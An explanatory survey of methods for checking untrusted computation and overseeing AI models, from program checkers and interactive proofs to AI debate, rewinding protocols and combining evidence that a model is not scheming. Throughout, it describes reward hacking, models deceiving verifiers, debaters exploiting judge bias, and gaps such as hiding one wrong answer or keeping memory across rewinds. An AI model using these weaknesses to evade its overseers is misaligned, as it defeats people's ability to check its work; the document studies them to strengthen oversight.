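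All these remedies work better with some direct evidence about which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove, with another argument about identical records, that even a complete record of training, including every answer, verdict and weight, cannot provide that evidence. No method that uses only the record can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer right answers. So the researchers audit some of the accepted answers, label them right or wrong, and use the labels to correct the training. In their experiment with a language model, correctness had been falling while rewards rose, and the correction reversed the fall. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's rewards for hacks, and it depends on auditors who can tell whether an answer is right.

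## Checking with the help of the untrusted system: program checkers, interactive proofs and debate

Developers usually try to keep an untrusted system away from its checker, but computer scientists have also designed protocols in which the verifier gets most of its help from the untrusted system. They have proved that in several of these protocols the verifier will almost certainly catch a wrong answer. These results are the strongest evidence against the strict version of the claim, because the verifier depends on the system's computation and may have nothing to compare the system with except copies of itself.

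### Checking a program by running it

Rerunning a program repeats any mistake in its code, and a separately written program may share the mistake, as Knight and Leveson found. In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers, which test one answer at a time and may do so by running the untrusted program on other inputs.

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. Let P be the program, x the input of interest and k a whole number that the user chooses. The checker must meet two conditions:

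- If P is right on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P is wrong on x, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

With k = 20, the chance of a wrong verdict in either case is less than one in a million. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the definition permits either verdict.

A checker could meet both conditions by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, but then the user would have to trust that solution instead. A useful checker must therefore run much faster than any program for the problem, not counting the time P takes to run when the checker calls it. A checker that fast can't solve the problem on its own, so it must work differently from P. This requirement restricts the checker's method, but the same programmer could still write both programs.

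One example is graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose P answers "yes" when asked whether two graphs are isomorphic. The checker marks a point in the first graph, for instance by attaching a distinctive tail to it, and uses P to find a point in the second graph that can be marked the same way with the graphs still isomorphic. It repeats this until it has matched every point, then checks directly that the lines match too. If P's answers don't lead to a valid matching, the checker outputs "buggy". A "no" from P is harder to check because there is no matching to inspect, and it requires a method from interactive proofs, described below.

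Kompella and Adleman's checker is for modular exponentiation, the calculation behind RSA encryption, which finds the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. It uses the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. The checker picks a random f and runs the program P to get all three values. If P's results for f and b + f are right but its result for b is wrong, the values won't satisfy this rule. The checker must first establish that P is right for most exponents, which it does by running P on more inputs, starting from squares that it can calculate itself. The number of multiplications is proportional to log b for the usual way of computing aᵇ, and to log log b for the checker. For an exponent of 2,048 bits, those logarithms are 2,048 and 11.

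A checker is also a program and can contain mistakes. In *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?*, Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic (2004) used formal methods to examine checkers from LEDA, a commercial software library. They found a logical error in the checker for maximum flow, the problem of finding how much a network can carry.

### Getting right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went further and used a faulty program to correct its own answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains their method, which works for linear functions, meaning functions where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

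Suppose P should compute the last two digits of 37x for any x from 0 to 99, with sums and differences wrapping round at 100. P is wrong on some inputs, including 43, which happens to be the one the user needs. The user picks a random number r and calculates

f(x) = P(x + r) − P(r)

If r is 25, P returns 16 for the input 68 and 25 for the input 25. The difference is −9, which is 91 modulo 100. This is correct, because 37 × 43 is 1,591, which ends in 91.

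Since r is random, x + r is also equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs. If P errs on at most 1/8 of inputs, each call is wrong with probability at most 1/8. The chance that either call is wrong is then at most 1/4, so each trial is right at least 3/4 of the time. The user repeats the trial with new values of r and takes the most common result. According to Warmbrand, 12 ln(1/β) trials are enough to reduce the chance of a wrong result to β, so 166 trials are enough for one in a million.

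The errors of the two calls don't have to be independent, because the proof adds their error rates instead of multiplying them. Suppose P is wrong on every number that ends in 3. Running P on 43 a thousand times would never reveal this systematic fault. But a trial for 43 fails only if r ends in 3 or 0, which happens 20% of the time.

The user still has to find out whether P is right on most inputs. The linearity test picks random x and y and compares P(x) + P(y) with P(x + y). If P keeps passing, it is probably close to a linear function. Moshkovitz (2016) points out in *Linearity Testing* that a test needs at least three calls to P, because some functions are far from linear even though any two of their values fit a linear function.

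The linearity test doesn't show which linear function P computes. A program that multiplies by 38 instead of 37 passes every time, and the correction method then always returns 38x. So Warmbrand's tester adds a neighbor test, which picks a random z and checks that P(z + 1) is 37 more than P(z). Knowing that f(1) is 37 rules out the other 99 linear functions, and this one value is all the outside evidence that the anchor version requires here.

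Self-correction works only if the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs. This is true of multiplying numbers, matrices or polynomials. But nobody knows how to use verdicts on two random contracts to judge whether a third is fair.

### A coin flip the prover cannot predict

Blum's definition treats P as a fixed program that always gives the same answer to the same question. A more capable system might remember earlier questions and adapt its answers to deceive the verifier. Interactive proofs allow for this. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that can flip coins but must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

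*Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023) states the two requirements. Completeness means that if the statement is true, some prover can convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above 1/3. Repeating the protocol can make both kinds of error arbitrarily rare.

The best-known example proves that two graphs are not isomorphic:

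1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels on that graph's points and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph that it thinks the verifier chose.
4. The verifier accepts the round if the prover is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time and has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. When a program reports that two graphs are not isomorphic, a program checker can use the same method with that program as the prover.

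The verifier doesn't need to be able to solve the problem or have a different origin from the prover. Both see the same two graphs, and they exchange messages throughout. But if the prover could see the coin, it could pass every round even when the graphs were isomorphic. A model verifying a copy of itself would therefore need real random numbers, because the copy might predict any that the verifier made up. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that such protocols have versions in which the verifier reveals its coin flips as it makes them. The prover still must not know the flips in advance.

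In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

### Copies in separate rooms

A verifier can check more if it questions two provers that cannot communicate. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but neither receives the other's questions. The class of problems the verifier can settle grows from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Most complexity theorists believe that NEXP is much larger than PSPACE.

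Questioning provers separately and comparing their answers, as police do with suspects, works just as well when the provers are identical. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, used this idea to check large computations. They wanted a single reliable PC to monitor many supercomputers running untrusted software. The solver rewrites the record of its computation in a form that spreads any error over much of the text. If the result is wrong, the checker will probably find a contradiction by reading a few random places. The statement that the solver claims to have proved must also be in an error-correcting code, or the solver could give a correct proof of a slightly different statement.

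The full record may be too long to write down, so the solver can instead supply a program that computes any requested part of it. But the program could mislead the checker by adapting its answers to earlier questions. Babai and colleagues prevent this by running a replica separately. After questioning the original, the checker picks one of its questions at random and puts it to the replica. If the answers differ, the checker rejects the result. Suppose the original changes one answer in 50 based on earlier questions. One comparison catches this with probability 1/50, but 230 repetitions catch it with probability 99%.

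The replica is used only to make the original answer as if it had fixed its whole record in advance. The checker then finds faults in that record by looking for contradictions. The replica can therefore still help, although under the strict version it would be worthless because it has the same code, and so the same faults, as the original.

### Debate between two copies of one model

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a protocol for questions that a person can't answer alone. Two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. Developers train the models by self-play, so both debaters may be copies of one model. The protocol relies on the debaters' opposed incentives rather than on different origins. Even a debater with the same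 weights as its opponent wins by exposing a mistake in what the opponent has said.

The game of Go is a good analogy. A beginner can't tell whether a champion program's move is good. But a second copy of the program can play the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends. The beginner then only has to count the score.

Another example is a debate about the number of primes up to 100. The right answer is 25, but Alice says 26. She has to say how many primes are in each half, and she claims 15 in the lower half and 11 in the upper. Bob points to the upper half, which has only 10. Alice then has to split her claim about that half in the same way. After seven splits, they reach a single number that Alice must call prime, such as 87. The judge divides it by 3 and Alice loses. The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether one number was prime, but Bob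 had to know how many primes each range contained.

Irving and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to show what debate could achieve in principle. They represent the judge as a polynomial-time program H, which receives the question q and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob replies with y, Alice can win exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true

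Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of statements, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE. Without a debate, the judge could settle only problems in NP, where a right answer has a short proof that the judge can check.

Debate therefore reaches the same class as an interactive proof with a single prover, but it has an advantage for AI oversight because its proof also works if the judge treats some steps of the computation as a black box. Shamir's proof needs access to the inner workings of the computation, which nobody has when some of the steps are human judgements.

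Debate may also require very little of the judge's attention. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem decidable by debate can be decided with a judge who consults the transcript only O(log n) times, where n is the size of the problem. This is plausible because 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one disputed step among a million.

### What debate assumes about the judge

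The theorem assumes that the judge applies H without error and that both debaters play as well as possible. For human judges, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say needs testing. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's refutation may depend on facts that both models accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing judges less prone to this bias, or training judges. But the goal of winning also gives debaters an incentive to learn to exploit a judge's bias.

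Debaters also need evidence that they cannot invent. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the judge the coin. They built a website where two people argue about whether a picture hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel and cannot lie about its color. In informal games the honest player usually won, often without needing the pixel. If Alice says that a point is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing it, so not revealing it amounts to admitting that she is right. The pixel is evidence from outside both debaters, as the anchor version requires.

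### What the experiments found

Irving and colleagues' main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that had learned to recognize digits from a few random pixels. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The same search program chose both players' moves.

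| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, if the liar can change its story | With debate, if the liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped most when the liar had to commit to an answer in advance. The lies that still succeeded mostly involved 8s and 9s. Players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not disprove a claim that the digit was an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

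Researchers have tested debates in ordinary language, mostly with questions about stories that the judge could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% with no help.

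These are large gains, but the debaters in both studies could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were real. Part of the improvement over judges with no help therefore comes from the judges reading some of the text. The comparison with consultancy is fairer, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that the experimenters told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. An adviser who was usually honest would mislead fewer judges.

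Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat consultancy, but it clearly improved on letting the judge answer directly only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters' advantage was greater ability. Overseers of very capable models will often face this kind of advantage.

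In the experiment closest to the original proposal, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against copies of itself. The judge model's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not have this effect. The gain is small, but both debaters had the same weights, so it came from their opposed incentives alone.

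Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had strong opinions about Covid-19. Debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, so debate made the sceptics more accurate but did not remove the bias that worried Irving and colleagues.

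### Lies that nobody can locate

In the debate about primes, Bob wins because he can tell which half of the range Alice is wrong about. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates in which Bob can't tell which part of Alice's argument is wrong, which is now called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a standard test that shows it is not, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice argues that no number in the lower half of the range of possible factors divides it, and that none in the upper half does either. One of these statements is false, but if Bob can't factor the number, he doesn't know which. He has to guess which half to dispute, and guess again each time the range is halved, about 1,000 times in all. He will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, which seems to the judge to confirm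 Alice's claim. Questioning Alice more closely would not help, because she may not know where her argument fails either.

In this case the judge could run Bob's test. But on a question such as whether a complicated design is safe, Bob might have good reason to think a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. The debate would then look the same as one in which Alice's argument is valid and Bob is stubborn.

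Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed two responses. Their doubly-efficient debate, published in 2023, applies to tasks that people could in principle carry out by following a procedure with a manageable number of steps, some of which may be human judgements. Bob follows the procedure, finds the first step at which Alice's record differs from his, and asks the judge to check that step. He needs only enough computing power to follow the procedure, even if Alice has vastly more. The method doesn't help with questions for which nobody has such a procedure.

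Their prover–estimator debate (2025) no longer requires Bob to find the false step. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. Suppose Bob knows that exactly one of 1,000 steps is false but not which one. He can give each a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know which step is false either, she can't find an estimate to beat.

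The guarantee applies only to arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. A valid argument with 1,000 essential steps doesn't qualify, since lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% could change the conclusion. An honest Alice therefore has to find a less sensitive argument, which may not exist for some true claims.

### Errors that both debaters believe

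Opposed incentives give Bob a reason to look for Alice's mistakes, but they don't give him knowledge that she lacks. If both models believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, Bob won't challenge the statement, because he expects to lose. Debates can be short only because the judge doesn't examine what both sides accept. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters disagree about one step of a mathematical proof, and the judge relies on three other statements that they agree on. If one of those three is false, the debate won't reveal it.

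Copies of one model are especially likely to share such errors, so the error version of the claim still applies to debate. Pairing different models would help only partly, since models from different companies also share many errors. Still, Goel and colleagues' results suggest that even a weaker opponent might be useful. Letting the debaters consult outside sources would also help, because Bob would then have both a reason and a way to find out that Alice is wrong.

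Debate does much better against errors that a model makes in only some of its attempts, and against deliberate lies. In both cases Bob has the knowledge to refute Alice, and the incentive makes him use it.

### Questioning one model again and again from the same state

The theory of debate assumes that at least one of the two models argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for some tasks and uses only one untrusted model. Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later, so the verifier can ask a question, rewind the model to the moment before, and ask a different one. The model has no memory of the first question, so its second answer can't depend on it. This has the same effect as questioning copies of the model that can't communicate.

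They consider long computations that repeatedly consult an outside source, such as a database or a person's judgement. For example, a model might read hundreds of pages of a company's records and report which laws the company has broken, where an expert would have to make a judgement about each passage. The protocol works roughly like this:

1. The model commits to an answer for every question that the computation would put to the source.
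2. The verifier uses rewinding to check that these answers really lead to the reported result.
3. The verifier puts a small random sample of the questions to the real source and compares the answers.

The sample is enough only if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share ε of the source's answers would not change the result. To support a false result, the model must have answered more than that share of the questions wrongly. If ε is 5%, the chance that 60 random questions miss all the wrong answers is less than 5%. The number of questions to sample depends on ε, not on the length of the computation.

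Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that consulted a digit classifier, similar to the judge in the first debate experiment, up to 67 million times. The verifier consulted it about 76 times and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. For the largest computations, the verifier took an eighth of the time of running the computation directly. But 76 random questions can give that much certainty only if a false result requires about 30% of the answers to be wrong, so these computations must have been very robust.

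Many important questions are not robust at all. A company breaks the law if it pays one bribe, even if the other 9,999 payments in its records are legal. A model could hide the bribe by giving one wrong answer, and a sample of 76 would almost certainly miss it.

The protocol also fails if the model has any memory that survives a rewind. An agent that can write to a file, send a message or leave a mark on a website could keep a record of what the verifier had already asked. The model must not be able to pass information from one questioning to the next, though it may share everything else with the verifier.

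### Judges who make mistakes

All these proofs assume that the verifier carries out each check correctly, but people often don't. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in a protocol where a person questions one language model. Each check that the model passes adds evidence for its claim. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or the allowed rounds run out.

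Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit whatever the model does, as long as one knows how often a single check can pass a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. But each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements, and the organizer checks one at random each time, with repeats allowed. If a faulty schedule breaks only one requirement, the organizer needs 59 checks to reduce the chance of accepting it to 5%. If the organizer also wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 59 only 55% of the time. Checking each requirement once would be better, since it would always reach the broken one and would pass a perfect schedule 82% of the time. But if every faulty schedule broke at least five requirements, 11 random checks would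 be enough, and a perfect schedule would pass 90% of the time. Random checks are therefore most useful when one error spreads widely, which is why Babai and colleagues put proofs into a form that spreads errors.

Some problems have this property without any special preparation. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes five independent checks at most about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five of these checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. The example depends on their assumptions about how tiring each task is, and their simulations used a second language model in place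 of the person.

A 2020 study by William Saunders and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, gives some reason for caution. Each human judge in the study saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Putting uncertain judgements back together

Debate works best on arguments that need every step to be true, because the opposing debater can win by refuting one step. But many important conclusions depend on several pieces of uncertain evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine such evidence when the uncertainties are related.

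They imagine ten research papers, all written by AI agents, that each report evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose each result is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the results are independent, together they favor that conclusion by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the same ten results. The evidence then favors the conclusion by at most 10 to 1. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is scheming is at least 1 in 11, instead of about 1 in 59,000.

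The uncertainty stated in each paper could be perfectly accurate. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack any overconfident one. Bob would find nothing to attack among Alice's ten points, because the mistake is in treating them as independent. He would have to challenge that assumption, and the judge would have to decide how likely the shared theory is to be wrong. Experts may disagree about that, and splitting the question further is not guaranteed to make it easy.

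Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this problem worse than it is for human researchers. Agents may share weights, training data and the biases of whatever model graded them, and they can produce far more papers than people can compare. People could more easily assess a small selection of key papers, but they would have to trust the agent that chose it. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on problems that experts can grade but non-experts can't, to see whether the methods help non-experts combine related evidence correctly.
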